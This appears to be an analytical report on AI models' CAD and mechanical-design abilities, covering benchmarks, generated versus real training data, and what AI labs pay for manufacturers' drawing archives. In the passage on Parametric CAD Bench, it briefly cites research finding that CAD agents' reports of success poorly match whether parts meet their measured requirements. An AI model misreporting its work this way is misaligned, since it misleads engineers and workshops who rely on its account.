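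The list is credible because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product. It is less clear from the list how far Astra is behind a human engineer, because human designs also go through several rounds of review before production. Some tolerance problems also go unnoticed in a small batch because a technician can file each case to fit, which would be impractical for ten thousand cases.

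Six days later, Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reported a better result. Claude designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and the prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry. About a year earlier, Anthropic's models could not reliably lay out a circuit board. But this result is about prototypes and their circuits, while OpenAI's complaints were mostly about what comes after the prototype.

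### Three abilities that are easy to confuse

Tests of AI design measure at least three abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

- **Reproducing a shape** means building a solid that looks like the target. The plate with a 12.10 mm hole does this almost perfectly.
- **Meeting a specification** means satisfying every stated requirement, including the tolerances. The same plate fails, because the hole is too wide.
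- **Designing something a factory can make** also requires knowledge of machines, materials, costs and assembly. A pocket with square inside corners may match its specification exactly, but no milling machine can cut it.

OpenAI's device test touched on all three, and the faults it revealed were mainly in manufacturing and tolerances. Most published scores measure how well a model can reproduce a shape.

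### BenchCAD and how quickly models caught up

BenchCAD, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2026, has 17,900 parts in 106 families, such as bevel gears, springs, flanges and twist drills. Experts wrote a program for each family that varies the dimensions to produce individual parts, so none of them came from a factory's archive. In 52 of the families, the dimensions follow published standards, such as DIN 338 for twist drills.

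The benchmark has four tasks. In one, the model writes a program that rebuilds a part from four views of it. In another, it changes an existing program according to a written instruction. In the other two, it answers numerical questions about a part, using pictures in one task and the part's program in the other. The main score for rebuilding is IoU, which measures the overlap between the model's solid and the correct one.

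The models did badly in May. The best general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.318 out of 1 overall for rebuilding parts. Models often recognised a part's family and got the rough outline right, but lost the details that make the part work. A spring, for example, needs the right end coils, spacing and wire cross-section as well as a helical outline. Zhang and colleagues write that such geometry looks right but turns out to be wrong when measured.

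Models also tended to replace difficult operations with simple ones. A CAD program can make the body of a twist drill by extending its cross-section along the axis while rotating it. If a model leaves out the rotation, the result is a rod with straight grooves instead of spiral ones. The models answered questions better when they had the part's CAD program instead of pictures, so some of their difficulty came from misreading the pictures.

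In the editing task, models had nearly mastered simple changes, such as replacing one value, but struggled with changes that involved several steps. When the researchers replaced the written instruction with a picture of the finished part, every model's score fell almost to zero, because the picture shows the part's shape but not its dimensions. An engineering drawing shows both, which is a good reason to give a model a dimensioned drawing when it works on a part, but this doesn't establish that the model needs to train on old drawings.

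By autumn the rebuilding task was close to solved. Pavlov and colleagues list these IoU scores from the BenchCAD leaderboard, several of them on subsets of 1,000 parts:

| Model | Pictures only | Pictures and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.279 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.355 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.706 | 0.834 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.730 | 0.962 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.747 | 0.963 |
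| GPT-6 Astra | – | 0.959 |

Stevenson (2026) reports in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* that the leading score was in the low 20s out of 100 when tracking began early in the year. Stevenson adds that a high score shows only that a model can copy a part from pictures, and that designing a new part takes more than this.

In the right-hand column, models have tools, so they can run their programs, look at the resulting parts, measure them and try again. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, this closed about 85% of the gap between its score without tools, 0.747, and a perfect score. Much of the model's apparent lack of CAD knowledge was therefore the lack of a way to check its work. This matters for anyone selling drawings, because an archive of drawings doesn't give a model a way to check its work.

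Even so, a model that scores 0.963 can make serious mistakes. The example plate scores 0.981 with one of its two holes missing, so a model could leave a hole out of every such part and still beat the best average on the leaderboard.

### BenchCAD 2.0 and the jump to 0.875

BenchCAD 2.0 is harder than the original and closer to real work. Its developers planned it around models that use tools, see what their program produced and revise it over several rounds. It covers assemblies and the connections on circuit boards as well as single parts. The task of rebuilding a single part has 23 public parts and 28 private ones, whose answers a model can't have seen in training.

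Pavlov and colleagues give the scoring rule for that task:

part score = 0.8 × IoU term + 0.2 × topology term

The IoU term uses a finer grid than before, with 128 cells per side, and subtracts the overlap expected by chance. The topology term compares the number of separate bodies, through-holes and internal cavities. A model that omits one of the plate's holes can now lose up to 0.2 points for that alone, which is an improvement.

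The plate with the 12.10 mm hole still gets almost full marks because even the finer grid is too coarse to register the error. The scoring also ignores absolute size. For single parts, BenchCAD 2.0 is therefore a better test of reproducing a shape, but it still doesn't measure tolerances.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored 0.59 on the private parts, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.58. All three had scored about 0.96 on the original benchmark. With 28 parts, one complete failure changes the average by almost 0.04, so the 0.01 difference is too small to rank the models. The drop from 0.96 is far too large to be due to chance.

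Pavlov and colleagues also describe individual failures by their own system, which has an easier task because it starts from a mesh of the part. It left out walls 0.7 mm thick, and on a part with 51 through-holes it built at most two. Thin walls and small holes account for little of a part's volume but often determine whether it is usable.

In its post, OpenAI reported that Astra averaged 0.594 across BenchCAD 2.0 and that a newer internal model scored 0.875. It gave no further details about the newer model. That score is about 47% higher than Astra's and closes nearly 70% of the gap between Astra and a perfect score of 1.

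Anthropic's models showed a similarly large improvement. *BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 on BenchCAD 2.1 in Anthropic's own coding tool, compared with 0.444 for Fable 5.1 in the same tool. With the benchmark's standard tools, Fable 5.2 scored 0.754. Version 2.1 has 100 cases in six tasks, some of which start from engineering drawings. Its scores are not directly comparable with those from version 2.0, so they don't show which company is ahead.

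### What the jump means for a supplier of drawings

A business that sells rebuilding tasks scored on shape alone depends on a weakness that may disappear within a few months. A broker who concluded from Astra's September results that models were weak at rebuilding difficult parts, and then began negotiating with manufacturers, would probably not have finished scanning by early November. By then, OpenAI had a model that had closed most of that gap.

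OpenAI has not explained the improvement. If it came from practice on CAD tasks, that would be encouraging for suppliers in general, because it would show that such tasks work. But a lab that already has good tasks, whether bought or made in-house, needs fewer new ones of the same kind. If the improvement came from better general reasoning, the outlook for suppliers is worse, because the next model may improve in the same way without any drawings.

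Anthropic worked with Diode Computers, which designs and manufactures circuit boards, to train Claude on simple tasks such as reading a chip's datasheet and working out which other parts the chip needs. So at least one lab has wanted help from a specialist hardware company. But Diode employs working board designers who can explain why an answer is wrong, while a licensed archive comes without such people unless the broker hires them.

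A supplier's best argument is that the scores leave out the faults in OpenAI's device. 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT 6.2 Astra疑似灰测* (2026) says it remains unclear whether the 0.875 reflects real manufacturing ability. The internal model may still choose tolerances badly, or it may have improved at that too, and a score that ignores a 0.1 mm error can't show which. OpenAI said Astra's faults helped it see what future models need to improve, which suggests that it wants training material on these points.

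However, OpenAI may be able to produce some of that material itself. Its hardware and infrastructure teams already use its models to edit CAD files, prepare manufacturing drawings and review designs, and the hardware team's token use has grown 23-fold since February. Whenever an engineer corrects a model's drawing, the company could save the mistake with its correction. Old archives rarely contain such pairs, and they contain no mistakes made by current models.

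### Assemblies and long specifications

The parts of a machine have to fit and work together, which is harder to get right than a single part. *AssemCAD* (Dong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first writes down the parts, the surfaces where they meet and the rules for joining them. Software then builds the assembly and checks that everything connects and nothing overlaps by mistake.

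The researchers call the result "production-ready", but they explain in a footnote that the term doesn't cover full optimisation for manufacturing processes, materials or tolerances. For example, the overlap check gives the same answer whether the bearing shaft's drawing specifies k6 or a tolerance that would leave the shaft loose, because the CAD model is the same.

Dong and colleagues give their system 62 engineering rules, for example that bearings must share an axis with their shaft. They took 41 from textbooks and wrote the other 21 to cover parts the textbooks left out. A seller can't charge much for general rules like these, because they are already in print.

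*IndustrialCAD-1400* (2026) tests whether models can design whole pieces of industrial equipment from a written request. Of its 1,400 requests, 400 each name a different type of equipment and a few features it must have. The other 1,000 are longer and form 250 groups of four, each group varying the dimensions of one basic design. They typically list 17 components or features and six numerical targets. One is for a pump on a steel frame of 3,900 by 1,600 mm, with 170 mm pipes, a 900 mm motor, 810 mm of clearance for maintenance, valves, a filter vessel and a heat exchanger.

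The model writes a program for Blender, a 3D graphics package, which renders the design from the front, from the top and at an angle. GPT-6 Astra compares these pictures with the request and gives a score from 0 to 100. A program that still fails after one repair attempt scores zero. There is no single correct design to compare with, so an unusual but sensible layout can score well.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first with 67.6, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 63.1, GLM-5.3 with 55.9 and MiniMax-M3 with 53.0. About 96% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programs produced a usable model, and those averaged roughly 70 points, so it lost most of its points on the designs rather than on broken code. Scores also varied by equipment type, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro getting 78 on conveyors but 67 on electrical enclosures. The scores probably understate what the best systems can do, because the researchers switched off the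 models' extended reasoning, limited the length of their answers, and did not test the strongest models from OpenAI or Anthropic as designers.

The score measures part of a model's ability to meet a specification. A judge can see in a picture whether the heat exchanger is missing. But each picture is 1,024 pixels wide, so on a frame 3,900 mm long, one pixel covers at least 3.8 mm. A 165 mm pipe that should be 170 mm would not fit the flange, but it would look only about one pixel too thin. The researchers treat exact measurements as optional, and these don't affect the main score.

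Parametric CAD Bench is closer to what a manufacturer needs from a test of exact dimensions because it has hand-written checks for each drawing. Pavlov and colleagues cite research showing that CAD agents' reports of success are a poor guide to whether a part meets its measured requirements, so a workshop could not safely rely on those reports instead.

### Reading a drawing and planning how to make the part

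A machinist who receives a drawing has to decide which piece of metal to start from, how to hold it, and which cuts to make in which order. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of the firm Amodo, gave this job to AI models. Andy drew two parts to be made on a lathe, a machine that spins the metal against a cutting tool. The models had to return a list of operations in a fixed format, and a program scored each list with about 30 to 50 pass/fail checks, including checks on the order of the steps and on whether the final cuts came within tolerance.

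The models sometimes managed the simpler part, but none produced a fully working plan for the harder one. A plan generally needs to pass every check, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Even a model that passed each of 40 checks 98% of the time would produce an error-free plan only about 45% of the time, assuming its mistakes were independent.

Andy offered the models a bar that was big enough for the part but left only 5 mm for holding it and cutting it off, and no model ever chose it. The models usually made a rough cut before the final one. They also aimed fairly consistently for the middle of the tolerance range, as a careful machinist would, so reading a tolerance printed next to a feature was not their main problem. They had more trouble with an M10 thread, which the machinist should turn to slightly less than 10 mm because cutting the thread makes it expand. The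 only clue to this was a tolerance class in the title block.

Other mistakes were more basic. Models confused a 12 mm diameter with an 8 mm one, and sometimes left the free end of the metal unsupported, which lets it bend away from the tool. Most models often didn't cut a little beyond the end of the part to leave room to separate it cleanly from the bar. They had done several of these things correctly elsewhere in the test. Asking them to review their plans didn't help, even with 20 lines of hints about common mistakes.

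The test is very small, covering only two parts on one type of machine, and it is out of date. It included Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than any Claude model in the BenchCAD table. Current models would probably do better, but how much better is unknown until someone repeats the test. It is still valuable because it comes closer than any of the benchmarks above to measuring a model's knowledge of how to get a part made.

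### Which mistakes an archive could help to correct

The table matches the mistakes from these tests with the records that could teach a model to avoid them. The last column is a rough guess at what an old family firm would have.

| Mistake | Useful records | Likely to be in the archive? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a hole or misreading a dimension | A drawing and its CAD file | Yes, if the firm kept both |
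| Choosing an unsuitable tolerance | Drawings of both parts that fit together, with inspection reports | The drawings, usually; the reports, less often |
| Forgetting a machining step | Work plans or the programs that ran the machines | Sometimes |
| Leaving out assembly details | Assembly drawings, instructions and revision notes | In part |
| Ignoring a factory's limits | Machine lists and designs that the workshop sent back | Seldom |

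An archive of drawings has the most material for correcting the mistakes in the first row, but models are quickly learning to avoid those mistakes without it. Generated parts can also teach this, and their answer keys are cheaper.

Tolerances are a more promising subject. A program can generate endless exercises about whether three parts will fit into a slot, because that is arithmetic. Good examples of which dimensions matter in a real machine, and which the designer can leave loose, are much harder to generate. Drawings that a workshop used for decades contain thousands of such decisions. Bearing manufacturers publish recommended fits, so a model may already be able to specify k6 for a shaft like the one in the example. The archive adds most where an experienced designer departed from those recommendations, preferably with a note that gives the reason.

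Old German archives are of little use for teaching a model the manufacturing limits that Astra overlooked, because a workshop that turned steel shafts in 1975 had very different limits from a contract manufacturer that makes small electronic devices today. The simplest remedy is to give the model the manufacturer's current design rules, which many such companies publish.

Andy suspects that machine shops' hard drives hold an "incredible RL dataset" of engineering and inspection drawings paired with the programs that cut the parts. A model could use them to practise turning a drawing into a machining plan, and a grader could compare its plan with one that had worked. The oldest drawings would be the least useful for this purpose, since many of them predate computer-controlled machines. A broker who wants to teach models how to get things made should probably ask a firm for its machine programs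 and inspection reports from the past twenty years before its drawings from the 1970s.

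## Whether training on CAD files helps with parts a model has not seen

A lab that licenses a pump maker's archive presumably wants a model that is better at pumps in general, and ideally at gearboxes too. The BenchCAD paper contains one of the clearest tests of whether training transfers in this way, because it trained a model on some families of parts and tested it on others.

Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They first fine-tuned it, training it to reproduce example answers, which were the CAD programs for pictured parts. Then they applied RL. They trained one version on all 106 BenchCAD families and another on 96, keeping the other ten for the test. For both versions, two thirds of the fine-tuning examples came from older collections of simpler shapes.

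All the test parts were new to the model, but some came from families it had practised on. The scores are IoU:

| Training | Parts from the 96 families | Parts from the other ten |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 96 families | 0.577 | 0.397 |
| Fine-tuning and RL on 96 families | 0.757 | 0.464 |
| Fine-tuning on all 106 families | 0.640 | 0.635 |
| Fine-tuning and RL on all 106 families | 0.753 | 0.761 |

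When the model trained without the ten families, RL added 0.18 to its score on familiar families but only 0.07 on the ten. That closed about 18% of the gap to the version that had trained on everything. Fine-tuning on the right families, without any RL, did more for the ten than RL on the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that generalization to unseen families remains limited, and the numbers support them. (Their table labels the ten families "OOD", for out-of-distribution, in every row. The 0.761 is still not a score on unseen families, because that version had trained on them.)

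Training on the 96 families gave the model some skill that transferred to the ten it had not seen, since a version trained only on the older collections scored near the bottom on those ten. Skill with common features transferred best. After fine-tuning without the ten families, the model used the hole command in 83% of the cases that needed it, compared with 93% for the version trained on every family. For lofts, which blend one cross-section into another, the figures were 22% and 78%, though the test had only 18 lofts.

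The test was hard because the researchers picked the ten from families whose operations the older collections lack, and because a model this small has little general knowledge of machines. A frontier model would probably transfer more of what it learned to new parts. Zhang and colleagues say that their generated parts don't capture hand-drawn tolerances, undocumented design intent or assembly information. The experiment therefore tests only the building of shapes, and can't show whether training a model on a pump maker's tolerances would help it choose better ones for a gearbox.

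### Human-designed parts against generated ones

*CAD-Recode* (Rukhovich, Dupont and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to directly comparing real and generated training data. It describes a small language model trained to turn a point cloud, a set of points on an object's surface, into a CAD program. Its generator makes each outline by adding and subtracting three to eight random circles and rectangles, then extends the outlines into solids and joins them. The resulting shapes look vaguely mechanical but serve no purpose.

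They trained one version on 160,000 of these parts and another on 160,000 models from DeepCAD, a collection of parts that people designed in the online CAD program Onshape. They then tested both on DeepCAD, on human-designed parts from Autodesk's Fusion 360 collection, and on CC3D, a set of noisy and incomplete 3D scans. The scores are again IoU:

| Training data | DeepCAD | Fusion 360 | CC3D |
|---|---|---|---|
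| 160,000 human-designed parts | 0.807 | 0.676 | 0.564 |
| 160,000 generated parts | 0.883 | 0.820 | 0.690 |
| 1 million generated parts | 0.920 | 0.878 | 0.742 |

Training on the generated parts gave better results on every test set, including DeepCAD's own. This is awkward for anyone selling real files, but the two training sets differed in more than their origin. The generated parts had more faces and edges, so each gave the model more to learn. The generator also rejected duplicates, while *Zero-to-CAD* (Ataei, Askari and colleagues, 2026) notes that removing them cuts DeepCAD from roughly 178,000 models to about 115,000. The greater variety of the generated parts probably explains much of the result, which suggests that an archive full of near-copies would be less useful for training.

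DeepCAD is also a poor substitute for a factory archive. Its parts are mostly simple, and the experiment did not use tolerances. Rukhovich and colleagues rounded every generated part to a grid with 200 steps along its longest side. On the 100 mm example plate, one step would be 0.5 mm, so the training data could not contain the difference between an acceptable hole and one that would get the plate scrapped.

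In *cadrille*, Kolodiazhnyi, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) found a better use for human-designed parts than adding their programs to the fine-tuning data. They first tried mixing DeepCAD's programs with a million generated ones, which made the model slightly worse. With images as input, its IoU fell from 0.776 to 0.752 on Fusion 360 and from 0.561 to 0.531 on CC3D. They attribute the drop to inconsistent building steps, since people in Onshape use commands that the generator never uses.

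Next they fine-tuned on generated programs alone and saved the human-designed parts for RL. They discarded the building steps and kept only the finished shapes, which are all a grader needs to calculate IoU. The score rose from 0.861 to 0.922 on DeepCAD and from 0.776 to 0.846 on Fusion 360. It also rose from 0.561 to 0.650 on CC3D, which was not used in training. The share of CC3D programs that failed to produce a valid part dropped from 7.7% to 0.1%.

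That looks like much better transfer than in BenchCAD, but a new collection is an easier test than a new family of parts. CC3D may contain plenty of brackets and plates like those in the other two collections, and a model that stops writing broken programs improves on every kind of part. It is also unclear how much the human designers contributed, because the main results include no run that applied RL to generated shapes, which might have worked just as well.

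The method is still encouraging for some archives. A firm that kept only the finished shapes could supply perfectly good RL tasks.

### What has happened in 2026

Newer models have overtaken both CAD-Recode and cadrille, which could only make solids by extending outlines. Most of the newer work relies even more on generated data. *Learning From Design Procedure To Generate CAD Programs for Data Augmentation* (2026) gives the usual reason, that CAD data sits mostly in closed systems and there is no equivalent of GitHub, the site where programmers share code. It describes generated programs whose geometry is closer to industrial designs than that of earlier collections. In *GIFT* (2026), a model produces extra training data from its own attempts, using geometric checks to sort them.

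*CADEvolve* (2026) uses a language model to repeatedly vary and extend hand-written programs, producing about 1.3 million programs with a much wider range of operations than CAD-Recode's. When Zhang and colleagues tested the model trained on these programs on BenchCAD, it scored an IoU of 0.750. Their own model scored 0.752 after fine-tuning and RL on all 106 families. CADEvolve came out three months before BenchCAD, so it reached almost the same score without training on the benchmark's parts.

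This is probably the best evidence that training on varied generated examples can prepare a model for unfamiliar families of parts. However, the two models differ in more than their data, so the data may not explain the whole result. CADEvolve was also far less likely to use the operations an engineer would expect, scoring 0.37 on that measure against the other model's 0.89, so it often produced the right shape in a form that would be awkward to edit.

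Cadrille scored only 0.068 on the same test. Its narrow training must have lowered the score, but the style of the pictures may have too. Doris and colleagues found that cadrille and CADEvolve both do much worse when pictures differ from the style they trained on. A drawing archive would probably cause the same problem, since a model trained on crisp, uniform drawings may do poorly on a faded one from 1975. Real scans could be worth buying for that reason alone, although a program can also add smudges and creases to a clean drawing.

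Zero-to-CAD gives a better idea of how well training on generated parts helps with parts designed by people. Ataei and colleagues work at Autodesk, which makes some of the most widely used CAD software, but they used no real CAD files. A language model described parts in 65 categories, such as brackets and pulleys, then wrote a program for each part, ran it and corrected the errors. This produced almost a million programs in about a week, on computers that would otherwise have been idle.

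They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B on the programs and tested it on generated parts and on ABC, a collection of human-designed ones. The average IoU was 0.747 on the generated parts and 0.377 on ABC. These averages leave out programs that failed to run. Multiplying each by the share that succeeded counts the failures as zero:

| Model | Generated parts | Human-designed parts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B before training | 0.01 | 0.01 |
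| Qwen3-VL-2B after training | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning setting | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Training on generated parts clearly helped the small model with human-designed ones, since it started from almost nothing. But most of the gain did not carry over, and the model lost its large lead over GPT-5.2, a general model that is now old. Training on human-designed parts might close some of that gap. Ataei and colleagues did not try this, and they say their study is not a controlled comparison of datasets. They point out that ABC can't supply examples for fine-tuning because it doesn't include the steps for building each part. It could supply shapes for RL, as in cadrille, which would be a good next experiment.

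The generator also has a weakness the sellers would expect, because it relies on what a language model has already learned, such as that a bracket needs mounting holes. It checks that each program produces a valid solid, but not that a workshop could make the part, since manufacturing rules depend on the process and the material.

A model may no longer need CAD training to rebuild shapes. Pavlov and colleagues gave an off-the-shelf model, Qwen3.8-27B, tools that measure a mesh and fit lines, arcs and holes to it. The model chooses which feature to build next, and the tools supply the measurements. With these tools, it beat CAD-trained models on five benchmarks, including two of real mechanical parts, where Pavlov and colleagues say CAD-trained models tend to lose much of their accuracy. Qwen3.8-27B is far larger than the two-billion-parameter models above, and the tools need a 3D mesh, so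 they would not help it read a drawing. But a lab has little reason to buy an archive for a problem it can solve by writing a tool.

### Why transfer decides what an archive is worth

Suppose a lab wants its model to handle fifty kinds of part. An archive for one kind raises the score on that kind by 10 points, which is the most that training can add. It also supplies some share of whatever improvement is still missing on every other kind, and that share is the transfer. The numbers are invented, but they show how much each archive adds to the average score over all fifty kinds, if every archive comes from a different sort of manufacturer:

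| Transfer | First archive | Second archive | Tenth archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 1.7 points | 0.2 points |
| Complete | 10 points | 0 points | 0 points |

If transfer is complete, any one of the fifty archives is enough for the lab, so the owners would have to undercut each other to make the sale. If there is no transfer, the nail maker's files improve the model only on nails, and a lab will pay much for them only if it has customers who care about nails.

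A broker should hope for moderate transfer. At 20%, each of the first few archives helps the lab far more than it would without transfer, and the lab still has a reason to buy another. But the tenth archive adds very little, so a business that plans to sell hundreds needs either weak transfer and a very patient customer, or a steady supply of unusual knowledge.

Different skills learned from the same archive probably transfer to different degrees. Choosing tolerances may well transfer less than reading the notation but more than knowing which wire cracks, because the reasons for a tight bearing seat in a pump also apply in a gearbox, while the right clearance around an impeller is more particular to pumps. If so, this is another reason tolerances are a seller's best subject.

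The published experiments can't confirm that. For shapes, they suggest that training on any one family helps only a little with others, at least in a small model, since a model that practiced on 96 families was still far behind on the other ten. CADEvolve's result suggests that a lab can make up for this by generating a wide range of practice examples. On this evidence, a lab should generate its practice in basic shapes and license archives for what a generator's author doesn't know, though nobody has publicly tested whether archives teach that knowledge.

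### The comparison that companies have not published

Brokers and labs are better placed than universities to run such a test because they have the private records. In October 2026, *MIT Technology Review* looked at the market for failed start-ups' code and messages and found that no company had released tests comparing training on real-world records with the alternatives, according to a summary on newsroomamerica.com (*MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs*, 2026).

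The lack of published results is only weak evidence against the records' usefulness. A lab that found them useful would not want to tell its competitors, and it could forbid its suppliers to publish. But a broker with an impressive result would have an obvious reason to ask for permission to publish it, since it would help the broker win new customers and persuade hesitant owners.

Buyers do distinguish between good and bad records. Nick Heiner, who leads work on RL environments at the data company Surge AI, told the magazine that one company's Slack messages can be worth more than another's messages, email and calendars combined, if the conversations have more variety and depth. Variety also mattered in the CAD experiments, where models learned less from 160,000 repetitive parts than from 160,000 varied ones. A lab offered "two million drawings" therefore can't tell much about their value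 from the number alone.

Shao reports that OOAK recently began measuring this by training small models on sets of records and checking whether the models' scores improve. The results help the company decide whether to recommend the records to a lab. Some of the records it tests are ones that no lab has asked for. A start-up can afford this approach. Rukhovich and colleagues trained CAD-Recode in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, although RL usually takes longer.

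A rising score can mislead, however, because almost any relevant practice will improve a small model that starts near zero. The test therefore needs a second copy of the model, trained for the same computing time on generated or public data. Records that teach a small model what H7 means would also look valuable in the test, but they would be worthless to a lab whose model has already learned it. The test can also undervalue difficult tasks, because a small model that fails every attempt learns nothing from RL, while a stronger one might learn a great deal. OOAK's method is probably good at weeding out bad records but less good at predicting how much a frontier model would gain. Shao gives no scores from these tests.

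### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would train one model on archive tasks and another on generated tasks, with equal compute, and score both on parts from manufacturers that were absent from training. It might use the archives of fifty manufacturers and hold out ten. It has to hold out whole firms to keep near-copies of the training parts out of the test. The experimenters would also need to look for parts that several firms share, such as a bracket that two suppliers made for the same customer.

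Four copies of a strong current model would then take part:

- one practises on tasks from the other forty archives
- one practises on generated tasks
- one practises on a mixture
- one gets no further training.

The three trained versions would use the same amount of computing and the same kind of grader, which would check tolerances. The version trained on generated tasks could get new ones throughout, while the version trained on archives might have to repeat some. That is fair, because a lab would face the same choice. The version trained on both matters because a lab that buys archives will keep using generated tasks too, and cadrille showed that combining the two can hurt results.

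The generator should imitate many drawing styles and add realistic damage. Mehdi found that layout and style alone can distinguish companies' drawings, and old scans also have stains and handwriting. If the generated drawings were all clean and uniform, the archive version might do better only because it had trained on messy scans.

The share of parts on which every critical dimension is within its limits is a better main score than intersection over union (IoU), which is too coarse. When the model chooses the tolerances itself, engineers could judge its choices without knowing which version of the model made them. Agreement with the original drawing should not be the only standard, because the original designer may have set tighter tolerances than the part needed.

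Some of the ten test firms should make the same products as a firm in the training set, and others should make products that no training firm makes. If training on a pump maker's archive helps with another pump maker's parts but not with gearboxes, each archive is useful mainly for its own kind of part. If it helps with both, a few archives may be enough. Repeating the training with archives from one, five, twenty and forty firms would show how quickly the benefit of each additional archive shrinks. The results would replace the invented numbers in the table above.

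Ten test firms is close to the minimum. If the advantage of archive training varies from firm to firm with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average over ten firms has a standard error of 5 ÷ √10, or about 1.6 points. An advantage of less than about 3.6 points could then be due to chance. Thousands more drawings from the same ten firms would hardly reduce this error, because it comes from differences between firms.

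General Data Company could run a smaller version of the test with an open model and a few suppliers' permission. It would need to publish only the scores and a description of the method, not the drawings. A small advantage over generated tasks would be hard to detect with so few firms, but a large one would be detectable, and a lab would need to see a large advantage before paying for forty archives.

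## What AI labs pay for private records and how long they may go on buying

General Data Company has not disclosed what it charges, so outsiders can't say what forty archives would cost a lab. Prices for other training tasks give a rough idea. In January 2026 a newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published Barber and Denain's findings from 18 interviews with people at AI developers and at start-ups that build RL environments. Several put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, and one founder said that $20,000 was rare but possible. Two founders independently said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much.

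### The price of a finished task

Suppose a manufacturer's archive yields 1,000 tasks. At these prices, the broker would receive:

| Sale to one lab | At $200 per task | At $2,000 per task |
|---|---|---|
| Without exclusive rights | $0.2 million | $2 million |
| With exclusive rights | $0.8–1 million | $8–10 million |

Forty such archives would cost a lab $8 million to $80 million without exclusive rights, and up to $400 million with them. The interviews were mainly about coding and office work, and mechanical engineering did not come up. A drawing task could sell for more, because few companies can supply one, or for less, because more of the labs' customers write software than design pumps.

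An exclusive sale brings in as much as selling the same tasks to four or five labs. Few companies train frontier models, so a broker that doubts it can find five buyers should probably take an exclusive offer. A cautious manufacturer may also prefer an exclusive sale, since only one lab then learns from its drawings.

The broker pays its costs out of this money. In an invented example, an engineer might need four hours at $75 an hour to check a drawing, write the task and test its grader. Each task then costs $300 to make, so selling it once for $200 loses $100 before the manufacturer is paid. Selling 1,000 tasks once each at $500 leaves $200,000 for the manufacturer, the software and the broker's other staff. The business would be much more profitable if software did most of the preparation.

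Sellers justify the higher prices by pointing to what labs spend on computing for each task they train on. Mechanize, a start-up that sells RL tasks, estimates this at around $2,400 per task, according to Barber and Denain. The cost rises as models make longer attempts. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* puts the average attempt at about 20,000 tokens on an older coding benchmark and about 100,000 on newer tasks.

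If half of a lab's $200 tasks are faulty, the lab pays 2 × $2,600, or $5,200, for each useful one. If only a tenth of its $2,000 tasks are faulty, each useful one costs $4,400 ÷ 0.9, or about $4,900, which makes the $2,000 tasks the better buy.

However, this assumes the lab spends the full amount on faulty tasks. If it can spot them after a tenth of the computing, a useful cheap task costs about $3,000 and a useful expensive one about $4,600. A grader that fails every attempt is easy to spot early. One that passes the plate with the 12.10 mm hole is much harder to spot and does more damage, because the model learns from it. Mechanize's argument therefore applies fairly well to tolerance tasks, if the seller can convince a lab that the graders are sound.

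### What companies receive for their records

Manufacturers supply records, which vary in price even more than tasks do. The largest known sale is of internal data from Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that shut down in May 2026. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a bankruptcy judge approved the sale in November. The data includes an estimated 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, which Google plans to use for training.

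Two companies that supply AI labs had also bid, with Mercor offering $7.5 million and micro1 $12.5 million (Shao, 2026, *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid*). Most sales are far smaller. heise online's *Lucrative internal data* describes an American trade in the archives of failed companies, while OOAK and micro1 also license records from companies still in business. Constantin (2026) lists micro1's advertised rates in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*.

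| Records | Price | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spirit Airlines' internal data | $10 million | The parties to a court-approved sale (Smalley) |
| A working company's records, licensed to micro1 | More than $100,000, $500,000 or $1 million, depending on the data | micro1 (Constantin) |
| A working company's records, licensed to OOAK | $50,000 to $1 million, or more if especially rare | OOAK's chief executive (Shao) |
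| A failed company's messages, emails and code | $10,000 to $100,000 | A company in the trade, via Forbes (heise online) |
| A failed start-up's code, bought by Turing, a data supplier | Tens of thousands of dollars on average | Turing's chief executive (Shao) |

The Spirit price is the only one a court has approved. The others come from companies that want to attract more sellers, customers or investors, so these companies may emphasise their more impressive deals. For example, the company in heise online's report had received more than $1 million for almost 100 data sets. Unless the total was far above $1 million, the average price was near the bottom of the range the company quoted.

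SimpleClosure, which winds up failed start-ups, began selling their data in April 2026. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs*, it has handled over 150 deals and expects to return more than $10 million to start-ups by the end of the year. That averages about $67,000 per deal if the number of deals stays near 150, and less if it grows. One founder, Keelan Miskell, netted roughly $25,000 for a crypto start-up's code and was still awaiting about $15,000 for its workspace data.

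An archive's value depends on how many good tasks someone can build from its records and on whether anyone else sells similar ones, so counting records is a poor way to price it. Google is paying about 1.7 cents per email or message, and at that rate 100,000 engineering drawings would bring in about $1,700. Shao found no reliable market average even for failed companies.

A German manufacturer can probably expect at least the prices that labs pay for failed companies' records. A closed start-up has no customers left to offend and no better use for its files, so it can accept almost any offer. A working manufacturer takes a risk when it releases its drawings and should want to be paid for that risk. The rates paid to working companies are a better comparison, although most of that money so far seems to go to firms whose records describe office work.

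### How much OOAK's success proves

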